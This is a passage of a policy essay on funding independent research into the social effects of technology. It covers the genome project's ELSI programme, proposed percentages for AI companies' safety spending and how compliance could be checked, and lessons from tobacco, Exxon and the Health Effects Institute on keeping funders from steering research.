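Hanna mainly complained that the programme had no clear way to get its findings to decision-makers. Researchers published in academic journals, and nobody had the job of turning the results into advice. Only citizens who knew how to write a grant application could influence the agenda. The first set of grants gave nearly $900,000 to eight lead researchers, all of them white men in universities or science policy organisations. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives had also found that the programme could not present policy recommendations effectively, and called for a separate advisory commission.

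Juengst replied that the programme had plenty of ways to reach officials, and that different problems called for different ones. He said its network of independent scholars, which he called an "un-commission", could follow a problem for years and take up unforeseen questions, whereas politicians can capture or dissolve a real commission. He was defending a programme he had run, but the guidance on family studies supports him. He also noted that Wexler briefed Hillary Clinton on the insurance report between courses at an awards dinner, but this example helps Hanna's case as much as his own, because few researchers can count on such an opportunity.

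Francis Collins, who replaced Watson as director in 1993, tried to make the working group more like a commission by giving it two professional staff and a wider membership. Early in 1996, he vetoed a plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Andrews, by then the group's chair, resigned in protest at the genome centre's interference in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said that its autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

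Collins and his counterpart at the DOE then appointed a joint NIH/DOE committee to evaluate the arrangements. In December 1996 the committee reported that the working group's responsibilities were "much too broad" for any single body. It also reported serious concerns about the group's independence, its lack of resources and the failure of the genome centre's staff to share essential information. The group's place in the bureaucracy was another obstacle, since one of its task forces was technically a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council.

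The committee wanted to keep the research grants inside the genome project, where researchers would stay in touch with the science, and to have a small expert committee oversee the grants. It wanted to move policy work to a new advisory committee under the health secretary and to coordinate research ethics across the NIH. It conceded that even with these changes, a completely independent critique of federal research might be impossible within the federal government.

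The remaining members of the working group resigned. The advisers who succeeded them have mainly reviewed the grants and suggested research priorities, while the health secretary set up an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998. According to Dolan and colleagues, Collins may have used the evaluation to get rid of an inconvenient group, or the evaluation may have moved policymaking to bodies better placed to do it. The evaluation cannot settle what his motives were, because he helped choose the evaluators. On either interpretation, the law protected the money but not the people who had tried to use the programme to make policy.

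### Whether to proceed at all

Most of the working group's critics wanted the programme to have more influence over how people used genetics. Others objected that the programme could not examine whether the genome project, at an expected cost of about $3 billion, was worth doing. Juengst accepts that the programme ruled out funding any discussion of whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. George Annas and Sherman Elias, who were among its first grant holders, called this perhaps the most important policy question of all. They left it off their list of research priorities because they thought the project was the wrong body to pay for an answer. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, shared many of the programme's concerns but refused to apply for funding, to protect its own independence.

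Juengst replied that outside reviewers judged the proposals and that researchers were free to publish what they found. Some of them did criticise the project. Dorothy Nelkin analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work, and Sahotra Sarkar used the project as the central case in a study of the limits of explaining disease through genes. After one review meeting, a geneticist remarked that he had never seen another federal science programme that "feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst also pointed out that scholars who fail to win grants, or refuse them, have biases too. That is true, but unlike grant holders, they do not have to worry about getting a grant renewed.

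The published criticism is evidence that researchers could speak freely. But Juengst also reports that after Collins began to push for practical results, staff had to defend historical and philosophical studies at increasing length before funding them, even when reviewers had already approved them. And he gives no example of a study that slowed the genome project or cost it money.

His best example of ELSI research holding a project back involves a plan separate from the Human Genome Project, in which population geneticists wanted to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. At a workshop in March 1993, a historian with an ELSI grant correctly predicted a hostile political reaction in poorer countries. Both the NIH and the DOE declined to support the plan until its promoters had established better relations with the people they wanted to study. A sponsor can turn down someone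 else's proposal much more easily than it can stop a project it has already begun.

In a 2022 retrospective, Dolan and colleagues concluded that agencies outside the NIH should make national science policy. They wanted the programme to make clear who was responsible for turning research into advice, though they did not think ELSI researchers should have to show a direct effect on policy. They also suspected that an institute trying to bring genomics into medicine would give low priority to work with no medical use, and that many of the projects it funded were really meant to recruit the public. They did not check this against the list of grants. Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, so the article is another sign that researchers can criticise the institute that pays them.

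### The programme in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025 the programme had funded more than 600 projects in 35 years, according to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). But the institute was struggling to communicate with researchers, because it had lost its communications staff and could not update its website. Its advisers suggested announcing research priorities in journal articles instead. They also asked the NIH for clearer definitions, because universities were interpreting its position on research into health disparities in different ways. Although the law guarantees the programme's share of the budget, the advisers thought it imperative for the institute to tell researchers that it still valued ELSI work and still had money for it.

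In May 2026 the institute proposed renewing its main calls for proposals with only minor changes (NHGRI, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)*, 2026). The existing calls were due to expire on November 19, 2026, and the government's forecast of a successor, posted in June, did not include the amount of money available.

The minimum for ELSI research depends on the institute's own budget. Hutter reports that the president's request for 2027 is $620 million, 6.5 per cent less than Congress provided for 2026. If Congress agreed and the cut were spread evenly, the minimum would also fall by 6.5 per cent, even if genetics raised as many social questions as before.

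## Setting the amount for AI developers

The 5 per cent minimum for research on the social effects of genetics applied to a budget that Congress set every year. The best-known percentages for AI companies apply to research funding, computing power or capital spending, so comparing them requires working out what each would cost.

### A third of research, a fifth of computing

In October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, a group of leading scientists called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal reported that the group included three winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, asks major technology companies and public funders to spend a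 third of their "AI R&D budget" on these goals. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

The group defined safety broadly, to include ways to oversee models, research into their inner workings, tests for dangerous abilities, defences against AI-enabled attacks and work on bias. It described a third of the budget as comparable to what companies spent on making models more capable. That would be true only if much of the budget went to neither purpose, because the remaining two thirds is twice as much. The group based its argument on the size of the risks and on an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. It did not estimate how much research the problems needed.

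Three months before the group's call, OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would not grow with the company. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, a fifth of today's stock will be a twentieth of its stock in a year and an eightieth in two years.

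*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to do the work, who said it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said the company never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

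In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, and moved the remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a report in The New Yorker that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The company had also promised the computing power to the problem, not to one team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. It could have counted work done elsewhere, so even the team's full budget would not have proved that OpenAI broke its promise.

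More recently, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that companies might pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund for outside assessors. They estimate that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. The audit comparison gives the figure a basis that the one-third proposal lacks, but only as a price for assessments, not as a guide to how much safety research a company should do.

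### What companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work during one week in July 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share was about 12 per cent for research that AI systems drove. Anthropic called both estimates conservative and said computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

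Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly, and the sample week ran from July 13 to July 20, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic also said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators would monitor the figures. A week is a short sample, since one large experiment could noticeably change the result. The method was also rough because, as the economist Li Gan notes, Anthropic relied on best-effort labels to decide which work was safety work. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which aims to make models more powerful.

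Dollar figures for safety spending are harder to find. Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that the returns on this spending were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The company has committed $200 million to working with governments to study AI's effects on the economy and society, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. Because this sum is fixed, it will become a smaller share of the company's budget as the company grows.

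OpenAI has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. The company says its grant helps make the fund one of the largest of its kind. None of this spending results from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord does not set an amount of computing power for safety.

### Choosing what to take a percentage of

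Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. A 5 per cent charge on revenue would have cost the company $58 million for the first period and $815 million for the second. The same charge on computing and infrastructure spending would have cost about $117 million and then $448 million. The cheaper option for Anthropic would therefore have changed from the revenue charge to the computing charge within a year.

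Revenue is the easiest of these bases to audit, because companies already have to account for it. But a company that was training a dangerous model would owe nothing until it sold something.

A rule based on capital spending, which is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and chips, would cover companies at that early stage. But whoever owns the data centre would pay. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. The buildings and chips that Amazon provides under that deal will count as Amazon's capital spending. Meta builds many of its own data centres, so it would pay far more than a company that rented the same capacity.

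A research budget is closer to what the one-third proposal was meant to rebalance, but it is hard to separate from a developer's other spending. The same chips can train models and answer customers' questions. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The share used for research can also change quickly. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If total spending had stayed the same, a charge on research would have fallen by a third.

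Measuring computing power directly would have exposed the shortage that the Superalignment team complained of. The measure would have to adjust for the chips' age, because an hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one. It would also undervalue research that needs little computing, such as mathematical theory.

A target for safety staff has the opposite weakness, because OpenAI could have met one while refusing the staff the chips they needed. Headcount also doesn't measure experience. By August 2024, eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had followed Sutskever and Leike out of the company, according to Fortune (2024). If a company replaced experienced people with the same number of beginners, its headcount would not change.

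Publication counts give widely different estimates of the share of AI research devoted to safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classified 383 of 2,157 generative-AI papers from five large companies, or 18 per cent, as safety and reliability research. That is many times the 1 to 3 per cent that Bengio and colleagues gave for AI publications in general. The higher figure covers only those five companies and uses a broad definition that includes making models more reliable. It also obscures gaps, since only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. Counting papers misses any research that a company doesn't publish.

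### Safety work that improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train a chatbot. People compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI lists this method among its techniques for aligning AI, which means making AI do what people intend. The method also makes a chatbot more helpful, and so easier to sell.

The Superalignment team's plan had the same ambiguity. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. A system that could do alignment research could probably also help make models more powerful.

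If a regulator counts all such work as safety, a company can meet its target with projects it would have paid for anyway. If the regulator counts none of it, companies have less reason to develop the safety methods they are most likely to use. Counting part of each project would be fairer, but somebody has to choose the fraction, and even the people doing the work may disagree about it.

Gan's simulations suggest that this overlap between safety and capability work matters more than uncertainty about how well safety research works. He imagines a regulator that must fix the shares of computing power in advance while limiting the services that customers lose. If safety work does nothing for capability, the probability of catastrophe stays within 0.15 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved with full knowledge. If safety work also advances capability, the gap can reach 5.9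 points, because the work delays progress less than the regulator expected and the regulator could have required more of it. The probabilities come from an assumed scenario, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than the numbers themselves.

### An example with 2026 figures

Meta's highest estimate of its capital spending for 2026 is $145 billion, and 0.05 per cent of that is $72.5 million. This overstates what Koivula and Tlaie's rule would raise, because Meta also buys equipment to run Facebook and Instagram and choose their advertisements. If half the spending were for general-purpose AI, Meta would owe about $36 million. Koivula and Tlaie's own range has the same problem, because they defined the charge as a share of spending on general-purpose AI but seem to have calculated it from companies' total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

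Anthropic's filing allows a similar calculation for research. Gan finds that at least 73 per cent of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, and 73 per cent of that is about $6.5 billion. This figure is only a stand-in for a research budget, because it includes free users and internal use, which are not research, and leaves out researchers' salaries.

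The table compares the results with the $8.2 million that METR spent in 2024.

| Charge | Applied to | Amount | Multiple of METR's 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Meta's capital spending, 2026 ($145 billion) | $72.5 million | 9 |
| 5% | Anthropic's research stand-in, first half of 2026 ($6.5 billion) | $325 million | 40 |
| One third | Anthropic's research stand-in, first half of 2026 ($6.5 billion) | $2.17 billion | 264 |

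METR has probably grown since 2024 and other groups could share the money, so outside groups could plausibly absorb $72.5 million within a few years. At $500,000 a year per researcher, including equipment and support, that would pay for 145 people. Payments of $325 million every six months would cover 1,300 people, and payments of $2.17 billion would cover nearly 8,700. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25. Outside groups would probably struggle to find thousands of suitable researchers quickly, and these sums come from just one developer.

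Outside teams could spend much more of the money on computing power, because this would let them run larger experiments without hiring anyone. Companies could also spend most of the one-third share internally, since Bengio and colleagues did not ask them to give it all away. Internal spending is limited by how quickly a company can move its own researchers and chips to safety projects.

Anthropic estimates that safety accounts for 6 per cent of its research computing, so a 5 per cent minimum for in-house work would not require the company to do anything new. A one-third minimum would require it to multiply that share by more than five.

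### The case against a fixed share, and the case for one

A fixed share gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research. A company that is short of its target can call a reliability project "safety" at no cost, while a new safety project costs money and takes chips away from product development. This incentive grows with the required share, so a one-third rule would give companies far more reason to stretch the definition of safety than a 5 per cent rule would.

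The share of its budget that a company spends on safety research doesn't measure the quality of that research. A company could spend a third of its budget repeating tests that its models already pass, while an inexpensive experiment could reveal a serious fault. If the required sum grew faster than the supply of capable researchers, companies would bid up salaries and fund weaker projects. But the shortage may not always be of people. The Superalignment team had ambitious ideas that it could not pursue because it lacked chips.

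A developer that spends a constant share on safety may also spend the money at the wrong time. In Gan's scenario of 18 months of rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the company keeps its usual division of computing power. Raising safety's share from 5 to about 15 per cent throughout, by taking computing power from customers, cuts the risk to 58 per cent. Starting at more than a third and reducing the share later cuts it to 51 per cent with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early has longer to reduce the danger. Real companies do not know when such a period has begun, so the better schedule is hard to write into law.

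A company can take the extra computing power from its capability research or from its customers. Under Gan's main assumptions, customers lose less if it comes from capability research, provided that research already uses more than about 64 per cent of the company's computing power. Anthropic's figure is 73 per cent, but this includes free users and internal use, so the true share for research could be below 64 per cent.

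The record of voluntary promises counts against these arguments. OpenAI's pledge was specific by the standards of the industry, with a percentage, a date and a deadline, yet the team at its centre lasted less than a year. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's computing power. He had no role in leading the team after November 2023, when he voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Five sources said the team's problems then got worse, although another said they had existed from the start. A legal minimum would not have depended on one executive's influence with his colleagues.

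A law could also ease competitive pressure on developers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its development alone, and that the company played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. Lack of cash does not explain this, since he calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about 60 times the $2.17 billion in the example. The company is concerned about falling behind its rivals, and a requirement that applied to every developer would reduce that risk.

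These arguments support a modest legal minimum better than they support one third. A minimum of around 5 per cent of research computing would protect safety teams from the kind of neglect that the Superalignment team described, and would be less likely to exceed what the available researchers could use. It would do little to increase research at a company that already uses more, and it would not improve the quality of the research.

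### Checking whether a company has complied

An outsider could check a company's compliance only if the company published:

- its total computing power for the whole year, by type of chip, and how much went to customers, research and internal use;
- its total research budget in money, including salaries;
- its definition of safety research and a list of the main projects it counted, marking those that also improved its products;
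- how much computing power its safety teams requested and how much they received;
- what it paid to outside groups, separately from what it spent on its own staff;
- figures for earlier years under the same definition, so that a change in labels does not look like a change in spending.

The record of requests would show a shortage that a total could hide. The public learned of the Superalignment team's rejected requests for chips only because people close to the team talked to a reporter, at a time when departing employees risked losing their shares in OpenAI if they criticised the company.

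Someone would still have to check whether the projects a company labels as safety research really are. Gan notes that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. An assessor could take a random sample of the projects that a company counted as safety research, read the plans that staff wrote before the work began, and ask what the company did with the results. Some plans would be too sensitive to publish, so the assessor would need access to them inside the company.

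## Keeping the payer from controlling the research

A large research budget does little for the public if the company that pays can steer the work. US cigarette makers spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades on a research council that never publicly concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Exxon's scientists did sound climate research while the company paid for advertisements that questioned their conclusions. But vehicle makers have helped fund an institute whose findings supported stricter limits on pollution, including pollution from vehicles.

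### The tobacco industry's research council

Late in 1953, scientists reported that tar condensed from cigarette smoke gave mice skin tumours. The heads of the largest US cigarette companies met in New York that December and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It played down the evidence and announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

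The council looked independent in some ways. A board of outside scientists judged grant applications, and grant recipients could publish their results. But the companies paid all the bills, and a Hill & Knowlton employee ran the office. The board's chairman, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. Under him, the council favoured research on heredity and the basic biology of cancer over direct tests of cigarettes.

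This did not require dishonest scientists. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Think about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings et al., 1991) reports a survey of people who held council grants in 1989. The great majority agreed that smoking causes serious disease, but few were studying its health effects. The companies could cite the grants as evidence that the question was still open, although most recipients thought it was settled.

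In the 1960s, the companies' lawyers began choosing some of the research themselves. These "special projects" used the council's name and money but bypassed its scientific board. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) examined internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and found that scientific merit played little part in the lawyers' choices. The lawyers wanted research that would draw attention to other causes of disease, and scientists who might testify for the industry in court or before Congress. They also paid for some projects through law firms, which let the companies argue for keeping the results secret as confidential legal work.

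The lawyers had the motive that Wagner describes. Research on smoking's harms could help the people who sued, so a lawyer defending the company had good reason not to commission a study of whether cigarettes cause cancer, even if a research director might want to know.

Freddy Homburger, a scientist who exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke for the council in the early 1970s, said it had changed his grant to a contract so that it could control publication. When he found cancer in the animals' throats, he said, the council's representatives pressed him to call the growths something milder and warned him that he would otherwise get no more money. Homburger had fallen out with the council, but his account fits what the industry's own papers show about the lawyers' role.

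The council closed as part of a 1998 settlement between the largest cigarette companies and most US states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, partly through the council.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon's scientists published some of the company's climate research in academic journals. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected the forecasts that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Some of the forecasts came from the company's own models and others from outside research that its scientists passed on to managers.

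On average, the forecasts were for warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Between 63 and 83 per cent of them were consistent with later observations, depending on how they were compared. Overall, the forecasts were at least as accurate as those by university and government scientists at the time. The company's scientists also dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

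ExxonMobil told the public something different. An earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), compared the company's internal documents and scientific papers with its paid advertisements that resembled newspaper opinion articles. About 80 per cent of the internal documents and 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers that took a position acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 per cent of the advertisements did so, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

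ExxonMobil denied misleading anyone and paid Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert in text analysis, to criticise the study. One objection was that many of the advertisements came from Mobil, which was a separate company until 1999, while much of the early research was Exxon's. Supran and Oreskes later analysed the companies separately and concluded that each had misled the public. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which helped pay for Supran and Oreskes's work, has also supported efforts to expose Exxon's record on climate. Both sides' funding is a reason to check their work, which is possible because the documents are public.

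The companies also acted through trade groups. The Global Climate Coalition, whose members included oil, coal and car companies, campaigned against limits on emissions in the 1990s. In 1995 its technical advisers wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect was well established. Their draft also explained why the main arguments of climate sceptics were unconvincing, but the coalition controlled what was published and removed that part before circulating the document.

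ExxonMobil went on to fund groups that questioned climate science. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for action on climate change, counted nearly $16 million in payments to 43 such groups between 1998 and 2005. These payments could delay action without producing any false measurements, because a call for more evidence sounds reasonable to anyone who does not know how much evidence already exists. Some people now make similar calls in AI policy.

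### Measuring the funding effect

Individual scandals may be unusual, so researchers have also compared many studies to look for a funding effect, the tendency of studies to favour their funders' interests. The evidence is best in medicine, where thousands of trials address similar questions and researchers often name the sponsor.

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published the review. It is one of the largest such comparisons, combining 75 papers that had each examined groups of these studies.

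| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results for effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results for harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, about 76 of every 100 industry studies would. The figures for harms are inconclusive because the interval includes both a large effect in the expected direction and a moderate one in the opposite direction. The conclusions of industry studies also matched their results less often, which suggests that some authors overstated their findings.

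Lundh and colleagues found no clear difference between industry studies and others on most of the standard checks for bias, and industry studies more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. So a reader who checked only a trial's methods could easily miss whatever caused the difference in results.

The funding effect was much larger in a dispute that the tobacco industry badly wanted to influence. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Barnes and Bero were two of the researchers who had studied the Brown & Williamson papers. Review articles sum up other people's research, so these were mostly based on the same evidence. Two assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes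 and Bero were testing.

Of the 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the 75 other reviews (13 per cent). That is about seven times the rate. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, peer-review status, subject and year of publication, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were still 88 times higher for authors with industry links. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, so they exaggerate the difference when one of the rates is close to 100 per cent. The confidence interval was wide, from 16 to 477, because only two of the industry-linked reviews concluded otherwise. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even the lowest figure is very large.

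Fewer than a quarter of the 106 review articles disclosed who had paid for them, so most readers would not have known which ones to treat with caution.

### What these comparisons cannot prove

Neither study assigned sponsors to researchers at random, so neither can prove that money changed anyone's conclusions. A company might fund people who already agree with it. Suppose that 100 honest researchers study a product and that 20 of them, because of the methods they prefer, usually find it harmless. If the company funds only those 20, it will sponsor mostly reassuring studies without altering any results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models this process and shows that a company can mislead a whole scientific community by giving more money to researchers whose methods happen to suit it, even if every researcher stays honest.

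In medicine, part of the difference could also be legitimate. A company usually runs several small studies before it pays for a large trial, and it drops the drugs that fail. Its large trials may succeed more often because the drugs are better. But a company can also make its results look better by testing its drug against a weak dose of a rival's, or by not publishing disappointing trials. The combined figures do not show how much each contributes.

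The remedy depends on how funding biases research. Training researchers or making them sign declarations of integrity might help if money changed their judgement, but neither would stop a company from picking its researchers in advance. Someone other than the payer would have to choose the projects and make sure that unfavourable results were published.

Developers may have a selfish reason to give up control of the research they pay for, since readers partly discount even good studies that a company controls. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of fictional drugs, and randomly varied both the sponsor and the quality of the methods. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for its trial, even when the trial was rigorous. The experiment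 tested cause and effect, but on people who read research rather than people who conduct it.

### The origins of the Health Effects Institute

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, and made vehicle makers responsible for testing the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each did research mostly to defend itself against the other's. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls this "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding.

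The head of the EPA and the chief executives of the vehicle companies spent 1978 and 1979 looking for an alternative. In 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in the Boston area. According to Ann Watson's *Project History and Organization* (1988), HEI's charter was to conduct, support and evaluate research on the health effects of vehicle emissions. Archibald Cox, who had been fired as Watergate special prosecutor for refusing to give way to a president, chaired the board for its first two decades. His record made him a good choice for an institute that needed to appear hard to pressure.

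HEI is a pooled fund, in which several developers pay and a separate body picks the recipients, but a government agency, the EPA, provides half of the core money. The other half comes from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines in the United States. The EPA counted 28 of these companies on a page last updated in 2023.

### How the institute separates money from decisions

Greenbaum was HEI's president when he described its structure, so he is not a neutral source, but the rules he describes are specific. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on who joins the board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without needing the sponsors' approval.

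The Research Committee invites proposals and chooses studies by competition. When a study is finished, the Review Committee examines it and writes a commentary, which HEI publishes with the researchers' report. The people who chose a project therefore don't judge whether it succeeded. Even without pressure from a company, a committee might be tempted to overlook faults in an expensive study it had backed.

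Researchers may publish in scientific journals as they like, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they performed. This makes it harder to report only the most striking results. HEI has access to all the underlying data and tries to make it available to other scientists. It publishes negative findings as well as positive ones.

Sponsors do have some influence. HEI consults them, along with environmental groups and others, on a research plan that it renews every five years. They can say which questions matter to them but have no role in selecting, overseeing or reviewing the studies. Watson describes a meeting in Dearborn, Michigan, in autumn 1985, where scientists presented outlines of their papers on vehicle pollution to an audience that included the sponsors. HEI later sent the drafts to outside reviewers. The project's steering committee included members of both the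 Research Committee and the Review Committee, so the two were not completely separate in planning.

HEI takes no position on policy. Its board worried that if it recommended a rule, people would dismiss its later findings as an attempt to defend that recommendation. Staying neutral probably helps HEI keep both sponsors, but it also means HEI will never tell the EPA that a limit is too weak. Others have to make that argument, and they usually have to find their own funding.

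All this costs money. In the year to June 2025, HEI spent $4.8 million on studies in its main air pollution programme and another $1.5 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). That is about 32 cents for each dollar of research. Even so, the 0.05 per cent charge on Meta's capital spending in the earlier example would raise more than five times HEI's entire revenue.

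### The Six Cities dispute

HEI faced its hardest test over a study it had not commissioned. Researchers at Harvard had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, was 26 per cent higher than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin, after allowing for smoking and other differences. Deaths were most strongly linked to fine particles, which come from burning fuel and are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. A second study found a similar pattern in American Cancer Society data on about half a million adults.

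In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies to set new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress doubted the results and demanded the raw data. Harvard refused to release the data publicly because its researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Each side had a reasonable case. Companies faced large costs because of calculations they could not check, but people might stop joining health studies if opponents of a regulation could obtain their medical histories.

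The EPA, the industry and Congress all called for HEI to reanalyse the data. HEI held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, who had not worked on either study. A panel of outside experts advised the team. The original researchers gave the team access to their data under conditions that protected participants' privacy.

Krewski's team first checked the data against original records, such as questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the published calculations. It found some mistakes, including an error that had left out about 1 per cent of the time the Harvard researchers had followed people. Correcting this raised the difference in death rates between the two cities from 26 to 28 per cent. The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as local climate and income.

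The main finding held up, but the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, for reasons the team could not fully explain. In the American Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also strongly associated with death, and adjusting for it weakened the link with fine particles. A separate panel from the Review Committee assessed the work, and HEI published everything in 2000.

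HEI published this result even though it was unwelcome to the vehicle makers that provided half of its core money. But the EPA provided the other half and had already used the original studies to justify its limits, so a sceptic could say that HEI had pleased its other sponsor. The best answer is that an outside team did the work, reported the awkward findings along with the helpful ones, and corrected an error even though the correction slightly strengthened the case for regulation.

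### Audits and later criticism

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed HEI in *Air Quality Standards* (1986). It counted 49 research projects with an estimated total cost of $15 million. Six years after its launch, HEI had completed only four of them, although the auditors expected reports on another 28 by late 1986. EPA and industry officials considered the work credible and objective. Because the companies matched the government's contributions, the EPA got $2 of research for every dollar it spent.

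The EPA rated at least 44 per cent of the research as highly relevant to its current decisions. More than half may not have been, which is natural when independent scientists choose the projects. The auditors suggested more open discussion between the agency and HEI so they could agree on more of the research. They found no reason to stop the funding. But much of their evidence on quality came from the sponsors' opinions, and sponsors may be happy with an institute for the wrong reasons. The Six Cities reanalysis is better evidence of independence, because one of the sponsors had something to lose.

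It did not end the argument over data. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind the two studies. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed a rule that could have stopped it from relying on research whose data were not public. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes HEI's objections that the best reviews consider all the relevant studies and that nobody had planned to cover the extra costs to researchers. HEI takes no policy positions, and this came close to being one, though HEI would probably say that it was defending scientific standards and not a particular limit on pollution. A federal court threw out the final version of the rule in 2021.

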